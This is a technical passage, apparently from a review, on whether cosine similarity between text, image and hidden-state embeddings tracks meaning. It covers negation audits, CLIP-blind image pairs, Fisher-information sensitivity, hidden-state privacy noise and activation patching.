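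The bottom-left and top-right cells are the natural ones to compare. In Frias's data, the reversals had an average word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and the restatements about 0.06. Frias compared the two for all 20 originals in nine configurations (seven embedding models with some variations in settings). In all 180 cases, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did.

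The toy average would produce the same pattern, so this is weaker evidence that the models ignore meaning than it looks. If two sentences have equal numbers of distinct words and a Jaccard overlap of $J$, they share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their words, which is also their cosine in the toy model. That cosine is 0.83 for the reversals and 0.12 for the restatements, whatever the words mean.

Frias then compared the cells within each column, where the amount of shared wording was about the same. Nine configurations, two tasks and two levels of overlap gave 36 comparisons of averages, and reversal now moved the embedding more in 29 of them. Frias had briefly treated the 180 cases as a main finding, but withdrew that interpretation after checking the overlap.

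A second measure, the AUROC, varied greatly with the test design. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings, so guessing gives 0.5. With the natural comparison, it was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest. With overlap matched, the same configurations scored between 0.44 and 0.82. When Frias measured how well cosine separated similar from different wording, the AUROC was at least 0.975 for every configuration.

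Cosine similarity therefore depended mostly on wording, but in some models it also depended on meaning. At high word overlap, two models, bge and mxbai, had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90 for separating reversals from paraphrases. Another model, nomic, was close to chance in the configuration used by a real system. "Study" and "trial" probably have more similar vectors than "withhold" and "administer", and this difference alone could separate many of the pairs. The results therefore don't show that bge and mxbai represent the meaning of whole sentences.

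The matched evidence is also much weaker than it may appear from the count of 29 of 36, because all 36 comparisons use the same 80 sentence pairs, with only 10 in each cell per task, and some configurations share a model. Bge's AUROC of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1. One language model generated the sentences, in the style of short clinical and software instructions, and one annotator labelled them. But the case against the natural comparison doesn't depend on the exact size of these effects, and Li and colleagues' results with two kinds of paraphrase support it independently.

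### Fixed similarity thresholds

Software developers often use a cosine threshold to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Frias reports default thresholds of 0.8 for an answer checker in the LlamaIndex library and 0.95 for a filter in the LangChain library that removes redundant documents. On the audit's sentences, the answer checker accepted 43% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. The filter discarded the disagreeing document 20% to 90% of the time.

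No single threshold works well if cosine similarity depends mainly on shared wording. A threshold low enough to accept a paraphrase in different words also accepts a one-word change that reverses the meaning. Frias found that the best thresholds for closely worded and differently worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56. Five thresholds from real software had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on same-meaning and opposite-meaning pairs) between 0.45 and 0.70, with a median of 0.525.

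Frias also tested a deployed safety check that compares an instruction with its rewritten version and flags the rewrite if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning, none of which scored below 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. The check also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites.

The threshold was too low, but raising it would hardly have helped, because even the best threshold, chosen using the test answers, had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.58. The highest cosine similarity between sentences with different meanings was 0.9997, but the distance between their hidden states was about six times the largest bf16 rounding error.

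To account for word overlap, Frias fitted a classifier that used both overlap and cosine. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75 on one set of rewrites but fell to 0.53 on a second set from a separate writing session. The faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50 in the first set and between 0.06 and 0.79 in the second, so the relationship the classifier relied on had changed. A model trained to detect contradictions also fell to about chance on the second set, so the failure wasn't specific to embeddings.

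### Reading the difference from the same embedding

If an embedding has lost a negation, no method can recover it from the embedding. Cao tested this by changing the similarity score without changing the embedding models. The method weights each entry of the vector, giving larger weights to entries that, on training examples, raise the cosine with the paraphrase more than the cosine with the negation.

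The main test was a benchmark that combines negations with antonyms and offers three possible paraphrases, so guessing gives 33% accuracy. Eight general-purpose models averaged 59% with ordinary cosine similarity. Weights learned from 200 examples raised the average to 74%, and weights learned from 1,000 raised it to 75%. The vectors therefore contained information that ordinary cosine similarity did not capture.

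Weights learned from simple negations in another dataset raised the average by only about 2 points, so much of the larger gain may come from patterns specific to the benchmark rather than from a general representation of negation. Those patterns were still in the embeddings, however, and a reader could use them.

Suppose that each word has its own entry in the toy average, and that two 30-word sentences are identical except that one has "now" where the other has "not". Reweighting the vectors by multiplying the entries for these two words by 10 lowers the cosine from 0.967 to $29/129$, or about 0.22, without adding any information.

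*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found a more direct trace of negation in the text embeddings of models that match images with text. Subtracting the embedding of a concept from the embedding of the same concept preceded by "not" left a difference that was 31% of the embedding's length. The differences for different concepts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. If the two embeddings have equal lengths, a difference of that size still leaves a cosine of 0.95 between them, so a high similarity score can coexist with a fairly consistent signal for "not".

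An embedding may preserve some details so weakly that a small change erases them. Kersting and colleagues added random noise to the embedding of a sentence about costs of $29 million, with a range of $7.7 to $87 million, and turned the result back into text with SONAR's decoder. All ten decoded versions kept the $29 million, but none had the right range. Several gave $7.7 to $8.7 million. Kersting and colleagues don't report what the decoder produced without noise, so the decoder itself may have caused some of these errors.

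A high cosine between a sentence and its negation shows that the negation changes the direction of the embedding only slightly. If a good paraphrase of the sentence has a lower cosine with it than the negation does, cosine is also unsuitable for deciding whether two sentences agree. Neither result shows that the encoder has lost the negation, because it is lost only if the two embeddings are identical or so close that noise hides the difference.

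### Training embeddings to separate small edits

Training can make embeddings more sensitive to small edits, but may also make them worse for search. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, trained four embedding models on search questions, with and without about 24,000 extra examples of sentences with negations, swapped words or changed spatial relations. The extra examples lowered the cosine for negations and spatial changes, but the results for swaps were less clear. They also reduced a standard measure of search quality on unfamiliar collections, by 8% to 9% in three small models and by 40% in a larger one.

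Ralev and colleagues attribute this to a conflict inherent in using one vector per text. Search requires texts on the same subject to be close together, which pushes the embedding towards a sum of the text's parts, with little record of who did what to whom. They informally state a theorem, based on earlier work, that no fixed cosine margin can separate every such edit from every paraphrase. The theorem is about cosine similarity and doesn't imply that an edited sentence has the same vector as the original.

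The training examples might explain part of the loss in search quality. Each one used an exact copy of a sentence as the match and the edited sentence as the non-match. A model can learn to do this task by moving embeddings apart after any change in wording, which would also separate paraphrases. Training on examples with real paraphrases as the matches would test whether the conflict is as severe as it looks.

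Ralev and colleagues also compared texts token by token instead of using one vector for each text. One method finds the most similar token in the second text for each token in the first, then averages those similarities. This improved search results but still gave edited sentences nearly the same scores as identical ones, presumably because almost every word still had a close match. Small networks trained on the full table of token similarities gave the edited sentences much lower scores, so the table contained a usable signal that was lost in the average.

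### Pooled embeddings and last-token states

These results don't transfer directly to the last-token states in the injectivity theorem, because many embedding models pool the states at all positions, combining them into one vector, usually by averaging. Two texts can have different states at every position and still have the same average. Other embedding models use the last token's state, but further training has adapted it for comparing texts.

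*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares averaged and last-token states at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. It counts a success when a sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. The averaged states generally did better, and on a dataset that mainly changes names, the last-token states were consistently worse.

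Averaging therefore can't be the only reason that similarly worded sentences have highly similar hidden states. The last token itself contributes heavily to the last-token state, and a small edit often leaves that token unchanged. Predicting the next token also doesn't require paraphrases to have similar states.

A more relevant test for these models is therefore how a negation affects their predictions. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared the probabilities of two answers to prompts with and without a negation. Most models nearly always preferred the right answer when the prompt had no negation, and all did much worse when it had one. But adding the negation consistently shifted the relative probability of the two answers in one direction. The model computes those probabilities from the last-token state, so the negation had changed that state in a way that affected the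 prediction, though often not enough to change which answer the model preferred.

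## Image pairs that an encoder scores as nearly identical

Images make it easier to tell whether a failure comes from an encoder or from its reader, because different systems often use the same image encoder. That encoder often comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP also has a text encoder, and each encoder turns its input into a single embedding. Training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its caption, and lowers it between those of the image and other captions. To choose between several captions for a photo, CLIP picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photo's.

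Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, feed the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, a small network converts this output into vectors that the language model processes like tokens. If the encoder's output doesn't contain a detail of the image, the language model can only guess it.

### CLIP-blind pairs

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) used cosine similarity to look for such missing details. They compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. From two large image collections, they picked pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. They reasoned that if two clearly different images have nearly the same CLIP embedding, CLIP must have encoded at least one of them ambiguously.

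The MMVP benchmark consists of questions about visible differences in 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. Models answer for each image separately and get credit for a pair only if both answers are correct, so guessing between two options gives 25%. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, and most of the other models scored below 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4V did better but was more than 50 points behind people, who answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. If people's errors were independent, scoring them by pairs would lower this only to about 92%.

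Tong and colleagues concluded that the models fail because CLIP overlooks important visual details. As further evidence, they sorted the questions into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. LLaVA-1.5 tended to do badly on the types where CLIP did badly at matching images to captions, with a correlation above 0.7. With only nine types, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.93. The two models could also struggle with the same questions for another reason. For example, captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing, so a model may get little practice connecting that detail to words even if the encoder preserves it.

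### The same encoder with a different reader

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, tested the inference from high cosine to lost information directly. They used What'sUp, a set of photographs in which two household objects stay the same and only their relative position changes. CLIP had to match each photo to one of two captions, such as "A dog left of a table" and "A dog right of a table". LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same encoder with the same weights, answered an equivalent question. What'sUp has two subsets, A and B:

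| Difference between the photos | Average CLIP cosine | CLIP, single photos | CLIP, pairs | LLaVA, single photos | LLaVA, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right (A) | 0.995 | 49.0% | 1.9% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| On or under (A) | 0.971 | 61.7% | 23.3% | 80.1% | 60.2% |
| Left or right (B) | 0.955 | 54.9% | 10.8% | 100% | 100% |
| In front or behind (B) | 0.902 | 51.5% | 7.8% | 98.5% | 97.1% |

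The cosine between two images was a poor guide to whether LLaVA could tell them apart. LLaVA got nearly every pair right where the cosine was 0.995 and did worst where it was 0.971. Part of the poor result came from the wording of the question, since scoring LLaVA's answers differently raised its accuracy on "on or under". Li, Koh and Du chose the question formats that worked best, which is reasonable for testing whether the information is available but overstates how reliably LLaVA uses it.

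CLIP's scores in the first row also show how it failed. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, but CLIP got only 1.9%. Together with its 49% accuracy on single photos, this means that it chose the same caption for both photos in about 94% of pairs. CLIP's choice depends on which side of a boundary the image falls. If $v$ is the image embedding and $t_L$ and $t_R$ are the caption embeddings, all of length 1, CLIP chooses "left" when

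$$v \cdot (t_L - t_R) > 0.$$

For both photos to be classified correctly, this quantity has to be positive for one and negative for the other. Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.995 differ by much more than a rounding error, but they are still close enough that they usually fall on the same side of the boundary.

Li, Koh and Du also tested other explanations for the gap between CLIP and LLaVA:

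- **Scoring:** They scored LLaVA by the probabilities it gave to two options, which is closer to how they scored CLIP. On MMVP, it still got 25.3% of pairs right, compared with 14.0% for CLIP.
- **Training data:** They fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA's training data, which includes about 13,000 examples with phrases such as "on the left". Its accuracy on single photos in the first row only rose to 50.5%. Adding captions with "left" and "right" swapped as wrong answers didn't help either.
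- **Text encoder:** They replaced CLIP's text encoder with one made from a Llama 2 language model. Accuracy was still about 50%.

They conclude that the likely cause is CLIP's method of matching images to text, in which one dot product has to represent every way a caption can fit an image. They didn't train CLIP from scratch or use larger batches, so different training might still fix the problem.

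Changing the language model that reads the encoder's output can also greatly change accuracy. Phi-3-V, another vision-language model with a frozen image encoder, answered every left-or-right pair correctly but only 13.7% of the front-or-behind pairs, compared with 97.1% for LLaVA. Without LLaVA's result, Phi-3-V's low score could easily have looked like evidence of a problem in the encoder.

### One embedding or 576 patch states

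LLaVA doesn't use CLIP's final embedding, so its success doesn't show that the embedding contains the positions of the objects. CLIP's image encoder is a transformer that divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 square patches and computes a state for each. The cosine of 0.995 compares two final embeddings, each a single vector of 768 numbers. For each image, LLaVA instead receives all 576 patch states of 1,024 numbers each, which is 768 times as many numbers as the final embedding has.

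As with averaged token states, two images can have different patch states and still share one embedding. If moving a dog from the left of a table to the right only swapped two patch states, their average would stay the same, but the individual patch states would still show which side the dog was on. CLIP doesn't compute its embedding as a plain average, but the same problem can arise whenever one vector summarises many.

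CLIP's encoder therefore does contain position information about these photographs. The failure arises either when CLIP compresses the patch states into one embedding or when it compares that embedding with captions. The experiment doesn't show which.

A revised version of the study, *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2025), emphasizes this difference more. It includes a variant of LLaVA that reads a single summary state from the encoder. It also lists patch states among the main reasons for LLaVA's success, along with position information and the ability to weight the image according to the question.

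### Differences that remain in the final embedding

The best evidence about the final embedding comes from a change to how Li, Koh and Du scored MMVP. Suppose that CLIP gives these invented scores to two photos of a dog:

| Photo | "Facing left" | "Facing right" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| Dog facing right | 0.248 | 0.245 | 0.003 |

CLIP gives "facing left" the higher score for both photos, so it fails the pair. But the margin is larger for the dog that is facing left. This passes Li, Koh and Du's relaxed test, which checks only whether the difference between the two images points towards the right captions. Under this test, random guessing succeeds 50% of the time.

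CLIP scored 64.0% on this test and LLaVA 73.3%. With 150 pairs, CLIP's result is about 3.4 standard errors above chance, so at least some of its final embeddings contain the visible difference in a form that comparison with CLIP's own captions can detect, even though Tong and colleagues selected these pairs for their high similarity in CLIP. But the signal is far from universal. A clear signal in 28% of pairs and chance performance in the rest would also give 64%. The embeddings in the other pairs could still differ in directions that these captions don't measure.

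A high cosine can also be appropriate if the encoder isn't given the question someone will ask. Li, Koh and Du turned LLaVA into an embedding model, still without changing the image encoder, and compared its embeddings with captions by cosine, as in CLIP. The model got 30.0% of MMVP pairs right when they included the question with the image, but only 9.3% without it, which is below CLIP's 14.0%. The question allows the model to emphasise the relevant detail, whereas a single fixed embedding has to represent everything someone might ask about.

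### Repairing the encoder

If CLIP's encoder contributes to these failures, improving it should help. Tong and colleagues interleaved CLIP's patch states with DINOv2's, which raised LLaVA-1.5's MMVP score from 24.7% to 28.0%, or by five pairs. The original LLaVA improved more, from 5.5% to 16.7%. Using a weighted sum of the two sets of states instead, with 75% of the weight on DINOv2, raised the original LLaVA's score to 18.7% but lowered its instruction-following score from 81.8 to 75.8. DINOv2's states may contain more visual detail, but the language model had more trouble using them.

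Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un2CLIP*, changed CLIP's encoder itself. They started with a generator that produces images from CLIP embeddings by removing noise step by step. They then froze the generator and adjusted the encoder $E$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_G(x_t, t, E(x)) \rVert^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is the image $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ added, $t$ sets the amount of noise, and $\epsilon_G$ is the generator's estimate of that noise. The estimate improves as the embedding gives the generator more useful detail.

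Repairing the encoder raised its score from 19.3% to 32.6% on MMVP-VLM, a related benchmark of 135 pairs that tests matching captions to images. When Li, Zhao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with the repaired encoder, its MMVP score rose from 24.7% to 31.3%. An earlier method, DIVA, also brought LLaVA to 31.3%, and the method from *GenHancer* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) brought it to 30.7%. The repairs don't help with every kind of detail. On the 15 MMVP-VLM pairs that test orientation, un2CLIP took the lower-resolution version of CLIP from two correct to none, and the higher-resolution version from none to one.

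These gains don't show that the original encoder had lost the information. The objective increases usable information, meaning the information that the frozen generator can extract from the embeddings. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe it as increasing the mutual information between images and embeddings, but that was already at its maximum if the original encoder gave every training image a different embedding.

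In another experiment, they adjusted the generator along with the encoder. This made the noise estimates slightly more accurate, but the score on MMVP-VLM was 27.4% instead of 32.6%. The embeddings had become more useful to the generator while moving away from the form that CLIP's text encoder could match.

LLaVA can also improve by about the same amount with its original encoder. Li, Koh and Du compared the model's predictions with and without the image, then boosted the words that the image made more likely. This raised LLaVA's MMVP score from 25.3% to 31.3%, the same as with the un2CLIP encoder. The un2CLIP encoder and this method each gained nine or ten pairs out of 150, and both left LLaVA far behind people.

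The cause of most of the remaining MMVP failures is unclear. If new readers trained on the relevant details, with access to every patch state, also failed, then the encoder probably lost those details. A better score after repairing the encoder is weaker evidence of loss, because a repair can either add missing details or make existing ones easier to read.

### Are CLIP's image similarities wrong?

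CLIP's high scores are errors only if the images should have been further apart. Some researchers have argued that CLIP's similarities between images are unreliable in general, because training compares images only with captions. On this view, two photos can each be the right distance from the caption "cat" while the distance between the photos is arbitrary.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that one caption leaves this freedom but many captions remove it. Suppose that the embeddings have $d$ dimensions, and put $d$ caption embeddings in the rows of a matrix $X_T$ and the image embeddings in the rows of $X_I$. If $S$ contains the cosines between captions and images, then

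$$X_I^\top = X_T^{-1} S,$$

so the captions determine every image embedding, and therefore every similarity between images. This requires linearly independent caption embeddings.

The argument shows that the similarities aren't arbitrary, but not that they are accurate. In two dimensions, if two caption embeddings point in directions 0.01 radians apart, an error of 0.001 in one cosine can move the recovered image embedding by about 0.1. Nearly parallel caption embeddings would therefore leave the distances between image embeddings poorly constrained, even though the equation has only one solution.

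Herzog and Wang's experiments are more convincing. Earlier work had taken CLIP's mediocre results at finding photos of the same animal in a collection of cats and dogs as evidence that its similarities were unreliable. CLIP scored 87.1 on this task, but DINOv2 scored 81.8 even though it was trained only on images. When Herzog and Wang instead gave CLIP 16 example photos of each animal, it classified 99.7% of the remaining photos correctly. A cat and a dog can reasonably have similar embeddings if they are in the same pose or setting, and the classifier learns from the examples which differences to use.

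They also tried ignoring directions in CLIP's embedding space along which the names of object categories differ little. This raised a larger CLIP model's average retrieval score across 13 datasets from 53.7 to 61.3, but lowered its scores for finding driving scenes with the same weather or time of day, so the right similarity score depends on the purpose. MMVP's selection rule treats DINOv2's low similarity as evidence of an important difference, but the two encoders may just weight features such as subject and pose differently.

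Herzog and Wang acknowledge that they have not strictly disproved the hypothesis. Their tasks also mostly involve broad categories, so the results don't show that CLIP preserves details such as which way a dog is facing.

### Models that don't use what they can see

Some failures on closely matched images come from the language model that reads the encoder's output, because the same model can report the detail correctly when asked differently. In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) selected images from pairs with CLIP cosine similarities between 0.96 and 0.99. They asked models yes-or-no questions about visible details, then asked them to describe the same details. LLaVA-1.6 with 13 billion parameters answered 35.6% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but described the details correctly 70.3% of the time. The image encoder doesn't receive the question,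 so it gave the language model the same output in both cases.

The gap probably overstates the problem, because the correct answer was always "no" and a model that tends to answer "yes" would score poorly. Even so, asking for a description first raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 60.4% to 71.3%.

Newer models can answer questions about closely matched images much more reliably. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 800 pairs by editing diagrams, charts and other images so that the answer to a question changed. The average CLIP similarity within a pair was 0.95. The largest model they tested, a version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering, answered correctly for 88.8% of one set of images and 84.4% of their counterparts, so it must have been right about both images in at least 73% of pairs. This result isn't directly comparable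 with LLaVA's 25% on MMVP, because the questions are different and Qwen3-VL uses a different encoder, in which the images may not be as similar as they are in CLIP.

Shi and colleagues let the same model reason about the first image, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and replaced the image with its counterpart. Accuracy fell to 34.1% because the model usually continued as if nothing had changed. It recovered to 85.4% when a separate message from the user asked the model to check the image again, even though all of the model's earlier reasoning was still there.

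The new image was available in both conditions, so the encoder can't explain the difference. Shi and colleagues found that the model attended much more to the image after the user's message than after its own remark. When they doubled the attention weights on the image after the swap in a smaller version of Qwen3-VL, without adding a message or changing the encoder, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%.

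## Small differences between hidden states that change behaviour

LLaVA could tell apart photos whose CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.995, so a model can answer differently for two inputs even when their embeddings are very similar. A tiny change in a language model's hidden state can also produce a very different prediction, and the arithmetic of the model's last step is simple enough to show how.

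### From a small angle to a different prediction

After the final layer, the model normalises the last-token state $h$ and takes its dot product with an output vector $u_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The odds between two tokens A and B (the ratio of their probabilities) depend only on the difference between their scores:

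$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{(u_A - u_B)\cdot h}.$$

Suppose the normalised state for one prompt has length 100, and the state for a second prompt equals the first plus a perpendicular vector of length 1. The cosine between the two states is $100/\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}$, or 0.99995. If the small vector points along $u_A - u_B$, which has length 5, the exponent rises by 5 and the odds are multiplied by $e^5 \approx 148$.

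For the first prompt, $u_A - u_B$ is at right angles to the state, so the exponent is 0 and the two tokens are equally likely. For the second, A is 148 times as likely as B. If no other token is plausible, the probability of A rises from 50% to 99.3%. A change of the same length at right angles to both $h$ and $u_A - u_B$ would give the same cosine but leave A and B equally likely.

### Measuring sensitivity in every direction

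The Fisher information matrix $F$ extends this calculation to the whole vocabulary. Take a state and a direction, and work out how fast the log probability of each token changes as the state moves in that direction. Then square these rates and average them, weighting each token by its probability. The matrix contains this average for every direction:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h)\, \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h)^\top\big].$$

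If the state moves by a small vector $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F\, \delta.$$

In the two-token example, moving one unit along $u_A - u_B$ changes the log-odds by 5. At equal odds, each log probability changes at a rate of 2.5, so $F$ in that direction is $2.5^2 = 6.25$. The formula is reliable only for small changes. For a step of 0.1, it gives 0.0313 nats and the exact value is 0.0309, but for a step of 1, it gives 3.1 nats and the exact value is 1.8.

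Now suppose that, for two particular directions at right angles to the state, the matrix is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 6.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.0001 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A step of 0.1 changes the prediction by 0.031 nats in the first direction and by 0.0000005 nats in the second. To have the same effect, a step in the second direction must be 250 times as long, or 25. If the original state has length 100, its cosine similarity with the changed state is 0.9999995 after the short step and 0.970 after the long one, yet by this formula both steps change the prediction equally.

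The same formula applies to states in earlier layers, where $F$ also includes everything the later layers do to the difference, such as amplifying or suppressing it.

### Sensitive directions in real models

Bell's *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* compares the directions in which prompts' hidden states differ with the directions to which predictions are sensitive. The study used last-token states from the middle layer of each of ten language models, which had 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters. Bell estimated $F$ from how the loss on sample prompts responded to small changes in the state, then selected the 128 directions to which the loss was most sensitive.

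The directions to which predictions are sensitive accounted for about as much of the distance between neighbouring states as 128 random directions would. Both shares were 23.8% in TinyLlama, while in Phi-2 the sensitive directions accounted for 25.7% and the random ones for 21.4%. The distance between two states is therefore a poor measure of how much of their difference lies in the sensitive directions.

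Bell then replaced the middle-layer state with only part of itself and ran the remaining layers. One version removed the 128 sensitive directions and the other kept nothing else. These are the median changes in the prediction, in nats:

| Model | Sensitive directions removed | Only sensitive directions kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2 XL | 7.01 | 4.26 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.006 | 3.05 |
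| Phi-2 | 0.023 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.201 | 10.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.058 | 8.85 |

In the newer models, removing the most sensitive directions made almost no difference. This is compatible with the formula, which covers only small changes, because deleting part of a state can be a large one. Suppose that the later layers turn one entry $x$ of the state into log-odds of $0.1\sin(50x)$. The slope can be as steep as 5, but the log-odds always stay between −0.1 and 0.1. Deleting the entry when $x = 2$ sets it to 0. The formula predicts that this will change the output distribution by about 9 nats, but the true change is about 0.0003 nats.

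The selected directions may also not have been very sensitive for the test prompts. For Mistral and the two 14-billion-parameter models, Bell selected them using only 200 prompts. In a check with two separate sets of 200, the directions from one set accounted for 99% of the measured sensitivity in that set but only 5% to 7% in the other. Random directions would account for about 3%. For the smaller models, Bell used 2,000 prompts, which should give more stable directions, but removing them still made almost no difference in TinyLlama and Phi-2. Unstable directions are therefore probably not the whole explanation.

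GPT-2 showed the reverse pattern, but this depends on the number of directions. When Bell used 32 directions in GPT-2 Small instead of 128, removing them changed the prediction by 2.3 nats and keeping only them changed it by 5.2, so keeping only them had the larger effect, as in the newer models. Removing 128 directions also takes away 17% of GPT-2 Small's dimensions but only 3% of Mistral's. The share removed can't explain everything, though, because removing 8% of GPT-2 XL's dimensions changed its predictions by 7 nats, while removing 6% of TinyLlama's changed them by only 0.006.

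In another experiment, Bell swapped parts of the hidden state between 25 pairs of unrelated prompts in Mistral. Replacing one prompt's sensitive part with the other's changed the prediction by 0.03 nats. Replacing everything except the sensitive part brought the prediction to within 0.59 nats of the other prompt's. Bell concludes that the model predicts from the part of the state outside the sensitive directions.

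That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The other part contains 3,968 of the 4,096 directions, so exchanging it is close to exchanging the whole state, and a random split of the same size might give similar results. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that the directions most sensitive to small changes hold the information the model uses. Conversely, a small change to a component might do harm even if deleting the component does not.

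### Noise that disrupts the model before it hides the prompt

Bell mainly asked whether adding noise to stored states could protect users' prompts. Without noise, a trained network given GPT-2 Small's layer-6 states at all positions recovered 94% of 32-token prompts exactly. A separate decoder given only the last-token state recovered no prompts exactly and got 7.8% of the tokens right.

Adding equally strong noise in every direction reduced exact recovery from all positions to 23%, but the network still got 95% of the tokens right. Noise that was stronger in the less sensitive entries reduced exact recovery to zero and token accuracy to 1.1%.

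Bell also tested an easier attack on last-token states, in which the attacker only has to pick the right prompt from a large set of candidates. Across 1,536 combinations of model, layer and noise, whenever the noise made the attack fail at least half the time, it also changed the model's most likely next token more than half the time. This is evidence that the states of different texts can be well separated relative to the noise a model tolerates. However, the candidates were different texts, and prompts that differ in one word could be much harder to tell apart.

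### Equally important features with unequal variance

A feature can be essential to a network's output and still account for little of the variation in its states. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed this by training networks to report several features of the same input. In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two yes-or-no features. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the network reported both correctly for every held-out input.

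In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that two features were equally important to a network's task, but in the last hidden layer the easy one explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Suppose that all the states have length 1 after centring, and that each feature moves the state back and forth along its own direction. Two inputs that differ only in the easy feature then have a squared distance of 4 × 0.5 = 2 and a cosine similarity of 0. Two inputs that differ only in the hard feature have a squared distance of 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, even though both pairs require the network to change exactly one answer.

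The researchers checked that the network used both components. Moving the hidden states along the direction for one feature reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test input. The other answer changed only when the movement was extremely large. A smaller movement was enough to reverse the answer about the hard feature, so the network was more sensitive to the component with less variance.

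This bias can mislead several kinds of analysis. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of the states, the network still answered every easy question correctly but did no better than chance on the hard ones. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard questions. They also compared networks using representational similarity analysis, a method related to CKA. Two networks that each computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Cosine distance gave similar results.

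Networks learn easy features first, which explains part of the gap. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Networks can also compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "either but not both", or by checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate patterns. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all the patterns in its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

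The harder feature doesn't always account for less of the variance. In one experiment on image networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, shape accounted for more of the variance than colour, although shape was harder to learn. The balance also depended on how often a feature occurred and, in transformers, on its position in the output. These were small networks trained on artificial tasks, so the ratio of 50% to 5% is not an estimate for large language models. But it does show that measuring a feature's share of the variance can't replace testing whether the network uses it.

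### Copying a state from one run into another

The most direct test of whether a model uses the difference between two states is to swap them. Researchers call this activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, which produces "Paris", and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, which produces "Rome".
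3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the state at one layer and position with the saved one.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the difference between the two states was enough to affect it. If nothing changes, the model may have used information at other positions, or the same information may have been available in several places.

Swapping hidden states between two prompts is almost certain to change the output if the swap is made before the first layer or after the last. Before the first layer, prompts that differ in one token have different vectors only at that token, so swapping that vector is the same as changing the input. After the final layer, swapping the last token's state transfers the whole prediction. Swaps in between are more informative, because the remaining layers can still use information from the original prompt at other positions.

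*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used nearly identical prompts to study how Qwen3 models choose rhymes. One prompt included the line "The children laughed in bliss" and the other "The children laughed in joy", and both began the next line with "until they all". When the researchers copied the state of "joy" into the run with "bliss", the model continued with "became a toy". Across five pairs of prompts, the strongest effect rose from 0.48 in the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.74 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The two smallest models showed little effect.

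The "joy" swap was in an early layer, so it was close to replacing the word itself. The line break comes after the changed word, so its state almost certainly differs between the two prompts, but swapping that state had no measurable effect on the rhyme in any of the models. With only five pairs, a small effect is still possible, but the models appear to make little or no use of the difference for this task.

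The effect of a difference can also change during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used prompts that described the same event with different starting years. Early in training, swapping the hidden state of the year in the early layers raised the task score by 0.08 to 0.32 in three models. Once the models were trained, the same swap lowered it by 0.67 to 0.74. The distance between the two states could not have shown that the models now used the year differently.

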